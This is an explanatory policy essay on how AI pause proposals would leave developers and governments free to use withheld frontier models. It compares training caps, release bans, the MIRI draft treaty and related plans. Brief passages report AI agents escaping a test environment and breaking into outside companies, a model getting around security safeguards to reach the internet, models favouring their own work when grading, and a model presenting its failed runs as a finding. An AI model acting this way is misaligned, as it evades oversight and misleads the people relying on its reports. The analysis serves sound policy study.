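# Do pauses on frontier AI let the pausers keep using withheld systems?

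## What does an AI pause stop, and what can its authors keep doing?

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to part of the work of building and selling the most capable AI systems, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Proposals nearly always concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The usual argument for a pause is that it would give people more time to prevent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up.

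"Pause" can refer to different restrictions, though. A company can stop training new models but keep selling old ones, or withhold a new model from customers but keep using it internally. A government can ban the public from using a technology but keep it for its intelligence agencies. So the pausers (the governments and companies that design, adopt or enforce a pause) may have systems that everyone else has to do without, depending on which activity the pause stops.

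### One model, from training run to product

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example because the company published the dates in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model.

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. It starts with pretraining, when computers adjust a huge set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. For this stage, Anthropic used material from the public internet, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It then used post-training to turn the raw predictor into an assistant meant to behave as the company wants. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Lawmakers who want to restrain training can set a compute cap, which is a legal limit on that number or on how many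 chips anyone may hold without monitoring.

Running a trained model is called inference. This includes answering customers' questions and writing code for the model's own developer. Each such job takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, and a developer that has just finished a large training run has plenty of chips for inference.

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use a model widely, to check that it would not damage the company's systems. Internal use began on February 24. Outsiders learned of the model only in March, through a data leak reported by Fortune (2026). In testing, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7 the company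 announced that it would not release the model generally. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a small number of organisations that maintain important software access for cybersecurity only. Anthropic added in a footnote that its safety policy had not required this decision.

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model related to the withheld one, as Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic's report (2026) explains that the two are configurations of the same model, and that Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. By then, Anthropic's staff had been working with a model of this class for fifteen weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

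Mythos Preview was a withheld model, one that its developer or a government keeps from the general public. Private use means any use of a withheld model by its developer, a government or chosen partners. It is broader than internal use and includes the Glasswing partners' work.

These stages differ in how easily anyone can undo them. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, made this point in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A company can end the risk from malicious customers by taking a model off the public market, and it can end the risks of internal use by stopping its staff from running the model. But once the weights exist, somebody may steal them, and halting further training doesn't remove that risk. So a pause that begins the day after a training run ends leaves the finished model where it is, and the pausers need a separate rule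 for what its holder may do with it.

### Four kinds of restraint

The best-known kind of pause is a cap on training, which forbids anyone to train a model past a set number of FLOP or, more loosely, a level of capability. Such a cap does not restrict inference, so a company that trained a model past the limit before the cap took effect can keep running it, sell it, or lend it to an army. The company may also be able to improve the model if the cap applies to each training run separately and its later runs stay under the limit.

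Restrictions on research can cover work that a training cap misses, such as the search for more efficient training methods. They can also forbid the use of existing models as researchers. On a small scale, Anthropic has a voluntary, experimental 14-day waiting period during which it will not use a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a larger scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses further work on it, other developers pause development of similar models, and everyone resumes after the danger has been dealt with. A holder of a strong model could still use it for anything outside the forbidden research. How much use that allows depends on how the restriction is worded. For instance, it is not obvious that using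 a failed model to answer legal questions counts as "further work" on it.

A ban on release lets the developer keep doing far more. The public can't use the model, but without further restrictions the developer can use it for any purpose, including designing its successor. If the ban covers only general release, the developer can also share the model with chosen partners. Some people in the industry support withholding models from release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, with some insiders arguing that the companies should stop training new models altogether. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

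Limits on particular uses keep the model available but forbid certain tasks, so the holder can still use it for anything the drafters didn't forbid. It also matters a good deal whom the limit binds. The Glasswing terms restricted Anthropic's partners to cybersecurity, while Anthropic's own employees had been using the model widely since February.

| Restraint | What it stops | What remains open to someone who already holds a strong model |
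|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | New training above a set size or capability | Running and selling the model; perhaps improving it in small runs |
| Restriction on research | Named kinds of work on more capable models | Running and selling the model for all other purposes |
| Ban on release | Access for the general public | Internal use, including work on a successor; perhaps sharing with partners |
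| Limit on particular uses | Named tasks, for the users whom the limit binds | Every other task |

Real pauses mix these restraints, and news reports do not always distinguish them. On November 30, 2026, Amodei published a second essay on pacing. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Neither restraint would by itself keep Anthropic's staff from running the models they already have. Lotz also reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. That delay would not by itself keep OpenAI's staff from running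 their existing models either. According to Mills's sources, both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell.

### What private use is for

The most consequential use of a withheld model may be to build the next one. If models come to do much of the work of building more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, an early lead could grow. A training cap blocks only the last step, the large training run. During the pause, a lab could still use its model to write code, plan experiments and look for better algorithms, then begin its next large run from a stronger position than rivals who had no such help. Nobody can yet say precisely how large this effect is. Anthropic judged in April that Mythos Preview fell short of compressing two years of AI progress into one, and attributed the model's gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research.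 It also wrote that it held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

A second use of a withheld model is to gain a commercial or strategic advantage outside AI research. Its developer can use it to do science, design products or find weaknesses in other people's software before anyone else has a comparable tool. Mills gives the example of an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The gain in that case was mostly knowledge and prestige, but the same head start in drug development or finance could be worth a great deal of money.

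Military and intelligence work deserves separate treatment because the party that wants it may also enforce the pause. Developers and governments already disagree about who sets the limits. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had turned down, and nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging them to resist. If a pause left these limits to each developer's contract, they would differ between companies.

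These purposes overlap. A model that finds a flaw in a web browser helps the browser's maker fix it, gives a software company a commercial advantage, and gives a spy agency a way to break in. Anthropic called Mythos Preview's cyber abilities "inherently dual-use" for this reason. An inspector who could see that a model was running, but not what it was working on, would have trouble telling which purpose it served.

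### Permission, omission and cheating

People who complain that pausers would "keep the good models for themselves" can mean two different things. The drafters may have explicitly permitted private use, for example with an exemption for safety research or national defence, in which case critics can read the exemption and argue about whether it is wise. Or the drafters may have written about training or release and never mentioned models that already exist. The remedy then is better drafting, because a developer that keeps using its model under such a text breaks no promise, even if many supporters of the pause had assumed that it would stop.

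A lab might secretly violate a pause by declaring that it had stopped running a model and running it anyway, or by training a new one in a hidden data centre. Arms control specialists use the term "breakout" for leaving or secretly violating an agreement to gain a lead before others can respond. Only detection and some penalty can deal with breakout, however well the agreement is worded. But secrecy alone is poor evidence of cheating. In the weeks before the March leak, Anthropic was using a model that the public had never heard of, and no pause prohibited this.

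### Three public appeals, 2023 to 2026

Most of the public argument about pausing goes back to Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of March 22, 2023 with more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and they looked forward to an "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. They therefore expected people to keep using existing systems, but the letter contains no rule for models that a lab had trained and not released. Such a rule hardly seemed necessary, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier and anyone could pay to use it. If the same wording were used in late 2026, with the limit set at the best model in existence, it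 would allow continued use of a model that only its developer could run. Felstead notes that no lab paused in response to the 2023 letter.

The Future of Life Institute's next large appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, targeted a kind of system rather than a training run. Released on October 22, 2025, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Since nobody has yet built such a system, every existing model,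 public or withheld, could stay in use. It is less clear whether a lab could use a withheld model for AI research, because the one-sentence statement offers no test for when that becomes development of superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, tries to fill this gap with treaty language in a draft international agreement.

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September (Fortune, 2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident led the company to pause its own model training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum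 grows for safety slowdown*). The letter's signatories asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow "automated AI development", but they did not call for an immediate pause. Their stated reason was that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone (full text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

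The phrase "automated AI development" brought the argument much closer to private use, because labs do this with their own models, often before release. One signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, asked for more openness about "internal deployment" as well as training. The letter's supporters also include the people with the most to gain from a loosely drawn pause. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. They may still be sincere, since a pause that covered internal use would hurt these companies more than anyone. Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, the company wants any credible pause to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". That list doesn't cover what each lab may do during the pause with the models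 it has already trained. Which pauses leave private use open, to whom, and with what effect?

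## Which pause proposals leave existing models in use?

Nearly all pause proposals leave existing models in use. Of the detailed proposals, only a draft treaty from 2023 would make governments and companies stop using the strongest models they already have. The rest restrict training or research, or let capabilities rise on a schedule, while existing models keep running. Very few have a clause on models that a developer has trained but not released, so whether the developer can keep using those models depends on each proposal's general rules.

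### The MIRI draft agreement

The most complete proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains fifteen draft articles, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The numbers in the draft are their best guesses, which they expect negotiators to revise.

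Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it first, open the code and data to review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of a finished model is capped at 10²³ FLOP, and Article II counts all training of models older than the agreement as further training.

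| Computation in one run | Training a new model from scratch | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

These limits are low enough that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the permitted computing power. According to the paper, 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, while 16 would need two years. Article V therefore confines any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to declared and monitored facilities. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Narrow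 applications such as drug discovery remain unrestricted.

The proposal by Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models. In their commentary, they list "running old models" among the activities allowed in a monitored data centre, and they see legitimate reasons to keep current versions of ChatGPT running. They also argue that a ban would be impractical, because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed limit and had published the weights of many. Nobody can stop people from using weights they have already downloaded, but governments can prevent large modifications.

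That argument is sound for published weights, but not for a withheld model, whose weights are on computers that one company controls. An inspector with the legal authority could have the model switched off. The comparison with ChatGPT doesn't fit either, because anyone can use ChatGPT. Both justifications apply to models already available to the public, and the draft gives withheld models the same permission only because it has no separate clause for them.

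The draft has no clause on internal use either, although Article VIII limits it indirectly. A lab could not lawfully use a withheld model to develop better training algorithms, because the article bans that research whether people or AI systems do it. The lab could still use the model to look for software flaws, design products or trade on financial markets.

Governments get no general exemption. Each member promises neither to conduct nor to permit training above the limit, so a military laboratory would have to obey the same ceiling as a company. Exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP are possible for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the head of the coalition's technical body deems safe. The draft does not prevent an army or intelligence agency from using an existing model. Article VII gives foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter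 for national security. The authors include this partly to make the agreement acceptable to militaries, but admit it could hurt the agreement if other members think it unfair.

Most of the companies that build frontier models are based in the two countries that would lead the coalition. Their governments would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus, so either could veto a change in the training limits or block a short-notice inspection of a data centre on its own soil. Other members may suggest amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. The two powers would still watch each other through their intelligence services. Any member may also act alone against a project that aims at superintelligence, by force as a last resort, but using an old model for espionage might not count as such a project.

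### What a newcomer could not build

Under the draft agreement, a company that finishes training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP the week before the agreement takes effect may keep running it. With approval, the company may also train the model further in runs of up to 10²³ FLOP each, and the draft has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had been trained above 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4.

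A competitor who starts a week later can lawfully use only a tenth of the computation. The draft also restricts research into the better methods that would normally close this gap, and monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Without these restrictions, a tenfold disadvantage would disappear at that rate in about 2.1 years, and catching up with a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4.2 years. If the restrictions work as intended, the competitor never catches up while the agreement lasts.

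The comparison is a little too harsh, because the competitor need not start from nothing. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a newcomer could download one of them and train it further within the limit. The agreement would therefore preserve the gap between the best published model and the best withheld model on the day it takes effect. The size of that gap depends on the date of signature, and a company that expected a treaty would have a reason to finish its largest training run first and keep the weights to itself.

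The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, since it treats states differently according to whether they had nuclear weapons by a cut-off date. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling on training runs below the existing frontier for safety. Nobody can predict what size of run will produce a dangerous model, so they want a margin large enough to also cover any algorithmic progress made despite the restrictions. Equal treatment would require either a higher limit for newcomers, which would add risk, or restrictions on the models that incumbents already hold.

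A third option would be to give everyone access to the incumbents' models, and the draft offers members some kinds of access. Members may own AI chips and run them under supervision, and they may buy more with a presumption of approval. Outsiders face a presumption of refusal, and the commentary suggests that members could also cut them off from rented chips and online models. Membership could be valuable to a country that now gets its AI from American or Chinese companies.

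But this access covers only hardware and whatever models the owners choose to sell. Article XIII lets the technical body test new models, but members "will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. The clause protects trade secrets during tests, and no other article requires anyone to share or license a model. A new member would get chips but could not use them to train a model as strong as the existing ones. It could use released models as a customer, but would have no right to use withheld ones. Access therefore answers the complaint about unequal training limits only to the extent that the strongest models are for sale.

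A member that left the agreement would give up more than it does by staying out of a training race. Under Article XV, it must give twelve months' notice, then surrender its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. It must also help the other members certify that it can no longer deploy systems above the agreement's thresholds. A country may therefore run a 10²⁵ FLOP model while it is a member but loses the ability to do so when it leaves. This makes sense as a guard against breakout, though it is unclear who would collect the chips if the United States or China left.

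### When running a model is dangerous too

Scher and colleagues qualify their own approach. If someone has already trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm simply by running, they write, "governance must apply controls to both inference and training". The same applies if a model can substantially automate AI development, since it might find more efficient algorithms and so make up for limits on hardware. They concede that controls on inference would be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could substantially automate AI development.

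Sixteen months later, that is much harder to maintain. Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for catastrophic harm, because of the hacking abilities Anthropic found in testing. No catastrophe followed, but the condition concerns what a model could do, and a hostile government or criminal group could use such a model to do very serious damage to the systems that hospitals, banks and power companies run on.

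How the evidence on automated research applies depends on what "substantially" means, and the draft gives no number. If it refers to the share of the work that models do, the frontier has probably passed that threshold, since Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) dates the takeover of coding agents to early this year. If it refers to a measured increase in the speed of progress, the answer is less certain. In April, Anthropic tentatively judged that Mythos Preview fell short of doubling that speed, but the labs reportedly now have stronger models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) reported empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but more doubt about how much this will accelerate capabilities.

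MIRI's reasoning favours treating the condition as met. It set its training limits low because nobody can tell in advance where the danger begins, and it would rather stop too early than too late. It would be odd to apply that caution to future models but wait for proof that models already running are dangerous. A government that signed the 2025 text today without adding rules on inference would be adopting it in circumstances for which MIRI said it was not enough.

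Read strictly, Article VII could shut down data centres that run the models the draft means to leave in use. It requires operators to power off AI hardware whenever the technical body cannot get enough assurance that nobody is using it for prohibited activities. The draft prohibits or controls restricted research, and the authors acknowledge that checking whether an old model is being used for such research is much harder than detecting a new training run. Negotiators would have to accept weaker assurance or place separate restrictions on the strongest existing models.

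### The draft that would ban possession

The 2023 draft treaty also sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it covers much more than training. Each member would have to ban anyone, including the armed forces, from building, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above the ceiling. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would stay legal if their developers and users could show that they followed suitable safeguards. The draft has no exemption for models that existed before the treaty or that a company uses only internally.

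As written, the treaty would require both Anthropic and the Pentagon to give up any model above its threshold, which removes the advantage that incumbents keep under the MIRI draft. But it would also outlaw dozens of models in everyday use. Governments could close the commercial services, but they could not recover published weights from everyone who has a copy, so a ban on keeping those copies would be mostly unenforceable.

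This difficulty does not arise for withheld models, which only a few organisations hold. Negotiators could exempt models whose weights are already public and apply the ban on possession and use, or a milder rule such as a licence, to withheld ones. I know of no technical reason why the two categories need the same rule.

The treaty describes an international agency that would study very powerful systems to learn how to control them, but it leaves open whether the agency could run systems that members are barred from running.

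### Plans that depend on continued use

In other proposals, people use AI models more heavily during the slowdown than before it. The most ambitious is Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). The forecasters who wrote it recommend the plan rather than predict it. Under the plan, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Each government can also destroy the other's computing power, which is meant to deter both from breaking the deal.

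According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author wrote part of the scenario, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training and selling models in data centres that both governments can audit. The two governments jointly raise a capability ceiling that applies to everyone, and the resulting models are available worldwide. Other countries join as observers with almost no vote, in return for access, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. In the mid-2030s, progress pauses at about the level of the most gifted humans. People then spend roughly a decade using millions or billions of these AIs to work on safety and most other problems.

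Newcomers fare much better under a shared ceiling than under a fixed limit on training, because a company that starts late may lawfully build a model as capable as the leader's, and public research would help it do so. A company could still use a model privately between training it and offering it to others. Astral Codex Ten's account describes no rule on how long that interval may last, and no separate rule for military use during the pause. It discusses military AI mainly as a form of cheating. The planners assume that each side might hide about 1.5% of its chips to train a dangerous system, and they calculate that gaining a decisive advantage this way would take more than a decade.

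*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the scenario explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing, but hardly explains how they would agree on which uses to permit. This omission is serious for private use, because both sides may know exactly which model is running and still disagree about whether it should be. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Washington would balk at giving Chinese companies algorithms and time to catch up, while Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The MIRI draft is open to the second of these objections. It lists the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks, but American companies would keep the models that embody their lead when the agreement is signed.

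The AI Futures Project's domestic proposals address internal use more directly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) begins with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, explicitly including internal ones. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power on inference for outside customers. A lab would then have no chips left to run a withheld model itself, even though no rule forbade the model. The effect would depend heavily on who counts as an outside customer, because a company that served its best model only to the Pentagon might comply. The paper's other options include reserved shares of computing power and a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research.

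The think tank IFP likewise proposes responding to dangerous levels of automated research by moving computing power and staff to inference, new applications and safety work. In both proposals, wide use of existing models is a benefit of slowing down, and the main danger is a lab using its best model for its own research. For withheld models, the distinction between these two uses is more useful than the one between training and inference, because running a lab's research assistant and running a customer's chatbot are both inference.

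### How a pause would end

Whoever keeps a strong model during a pause will also be well placed when the pause ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the neglected question of how a pause would end, assuming that the NATO countries and China had signed a compute cap like MIRI's. He surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending it. The treaties mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave.

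His recommended agreement lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members cannot agree on the conditions, they may extend the cap by two years or let it end. A member may withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest-built frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, because members need time to respond if an outsider starts building one. MIRI's draft requires a withdrawing member to give twelve months' notice and surrender the chips.

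Finke expects that people could keep deploying systems at least as powerful as today's without restriction. He makes no recommendation on internal or military use. He warns that developers who expect a cap to lapse could prepare to expand before it expires, and that members might have to amend the restrictions to prevent this. A withheld model would be very useful for such preparation, since its owner could use it for AI research for all five years. MIRI's rules would make it illegal to search for better algorithms, though violations might go undetected. The cap that Finke assumes, however, restricts only the computation used in training.

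Finke also considers making a joint international AI project a condition for relaxing the cap. The project could develop more advanced systems while everyone else remained under the original limits. A single organization would then hold the most advanced systems, instead of competing countries and companies, and he notes that it could become powerful relative to any member state. The members would need to agree on who may use the project's models, and for what, before it trained the first one.

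## What can a lab or government gain from a model it withholds?

A company that withholds its best model gives up the money it could earn by selling access, but its staff can use the model for work that nobody outside can do. The most valuable such work is probably AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that AI researchers are a frontier company's scarcest and most valuable staff. A company whose model could do their work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth far more than the income from selling access. The company would also have a reason to keep the model off the market, since competitors could otherwise buy access and speed up their own research, so the company furthest ahead can most easily extend its lead.

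Staff can also get more out of a model than customers can. Stix and colleagues point out that labs experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, and that safeguards often make a model less capable. A lab could let its model read unpublished research, edit the company's code and run experiments on its chips, though in 2025 there was no public evidence of how far labs did this. Labs can also run their models far more than the public can. Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. If that is even roughly right, a developer would keep an advantage after releasing its model.

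### How a model helps to build its successor

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the process into three steps. A more capable model provides more research labour. That labour, together with chips for experiments, increases the total research effort. The larger effort produces a still more capable model, and the cycle repeats. For progress to keep accelerating, each cycle must make the next one faster even if the lab gets no new chips.

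The step from labour to research effort is the most doubtful. A model can propose a thousand ideas for better training in an afternoon, but testing each one uses chips. If chips are the limiting factor, extra labour adds little. Davidson argues that recent progress at Anthropic rules out the strictest version of this objection, because progress roughly doubled in speed while growth in computing power did not accelerate. He still thinks a shortage of chips could slow the cycle later. Some of the best training methods may also work only in very large runs, and a lab limited to small runs would never find those.

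Both objections would be stronger during a pause. Under a cap on training, a lab could use a withheld model to develop methods in small runs, but it would have to guess which methods would still work in large runs. The cap would make the withheld model less useful for research even if the rules of the pause didn't cover internal use.

### How much of the research models do now

Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, described the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the result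 on a six-level scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it entirely alone.

An obvious weakness is that Claude graded Claude. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests at Epoch AI in which models preferred their own output to better work by people. A similar bias could inflate the 26%, but it would not easily explain the rise since February. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that it expects these numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow down.

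OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covered research tasks that staff had handed to agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The company estimated that agents completed 46% of these without help in October, up from 23% in March. Since researchers chose which tasks to hand over, this does not mean that agents could do 46% of a researcher's job. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success varied widely by task, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Udinmwen also reported that top researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

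Neither figure measures how much faster a lab improves its models. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

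METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. It also depends on internal models that outsiders can't use. Those models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue this from public models alone. A lab therefore knows sooner than anyone else how urgent a pause is and how much it would give up by accepting one.

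A speed-up of this size could make a large difference under a cap that restricts only training. Suppose the cap lasts two years and better algorithms divide the computation needed for a given capability by three each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues cite. By the end, an ordinary lab could get as much from a permitted training run as from one nine times larger at the start. If a lab's withheld model doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, its run would match one 81 times larger, a ninefold advantage over the ordinary lab. If the model sped up progress by a factor of 1.4, the advantage would be about 2.4-fold, and by a factor of 1.1, only about 1.25-fold.

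This calculation is rough and probably overstates the advantage of the lab with the withheld model. Its competitor could use public models for the same research, and METR measured progress at a company whose computing power was growing. The advantage could be trivial or enormous, depending on a number that nobody outside the labs can measure well.

### Where the models fall short

Most of these measurements favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. Labs can train a model on mathematics or code by automatically rewarding correct answers, but it is much harder to do this for choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other abilities might have sped up less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models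 to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI has tested models on its employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In November, Hong reported that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explained the grading in October, when the best of an earlier set of models met 65% of the requirements on average. An employee would have had to redo work of that quality. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A lab that let a model like this run its research unsupervised could waste a lot of computing power on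 false leads.

However, Epoch's result is less damning than it sounds. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it well enough, so the result leaves out some work that a model could already do. A model that falls short of the full standard can also save researchers a lot of time if finding and fixing its mistakes takes less time than doing the work. And Epoch tested public models, so its result doesn't show the limits of what withheld ones can do.

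Counts of activity are weaker evidence of an advantage. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey about model use, partly because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. OpenAI also expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity. The September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) noted that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

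Researchers disagree about how soon these weaknesses will disappear. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Even Erdil's figure is high enough for a government to worry about which lab has the strongest model when a pause begins.

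### What a lead of a few months amounts to

METR also estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's researchers time people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If a lab's internal model is *g* months ahead of the best public one on this trend, its time horizon is 2^(*g*/3.6) times as long.

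| Lead over public models | Ratio of time horizons | Internal time horizon if the public one is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 40 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 58 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | about 270 hours |

The fifteen-week head start that Anthropic's staff had with a Mythos-class model corresponds to a time-horizon ratio of about 1.9. The ratio compares only the length of tasks that models can complete, and a model still fails half the tasks that are as long as its time horizon. A lab whose model has ten times the time horizon isn't ten times as productive or powerful.

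A pause would also change the trend, and its effect on the gap depends on what it stops. Suppose a lab is two months ahead when a six-month pause begins. If the pause bans only release, and the lab keeps improving its internal models at the usual rate, its lead grows to eight months and the ratio rises from 1.5 to about 4.7. If the pause stops all training, the internal and public models both stay roughly as capable as they were, so the ratio remains near 1.5, apart from whatever the lab gains from better tools for using the same model.

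### Hacking, trade secrets and state power

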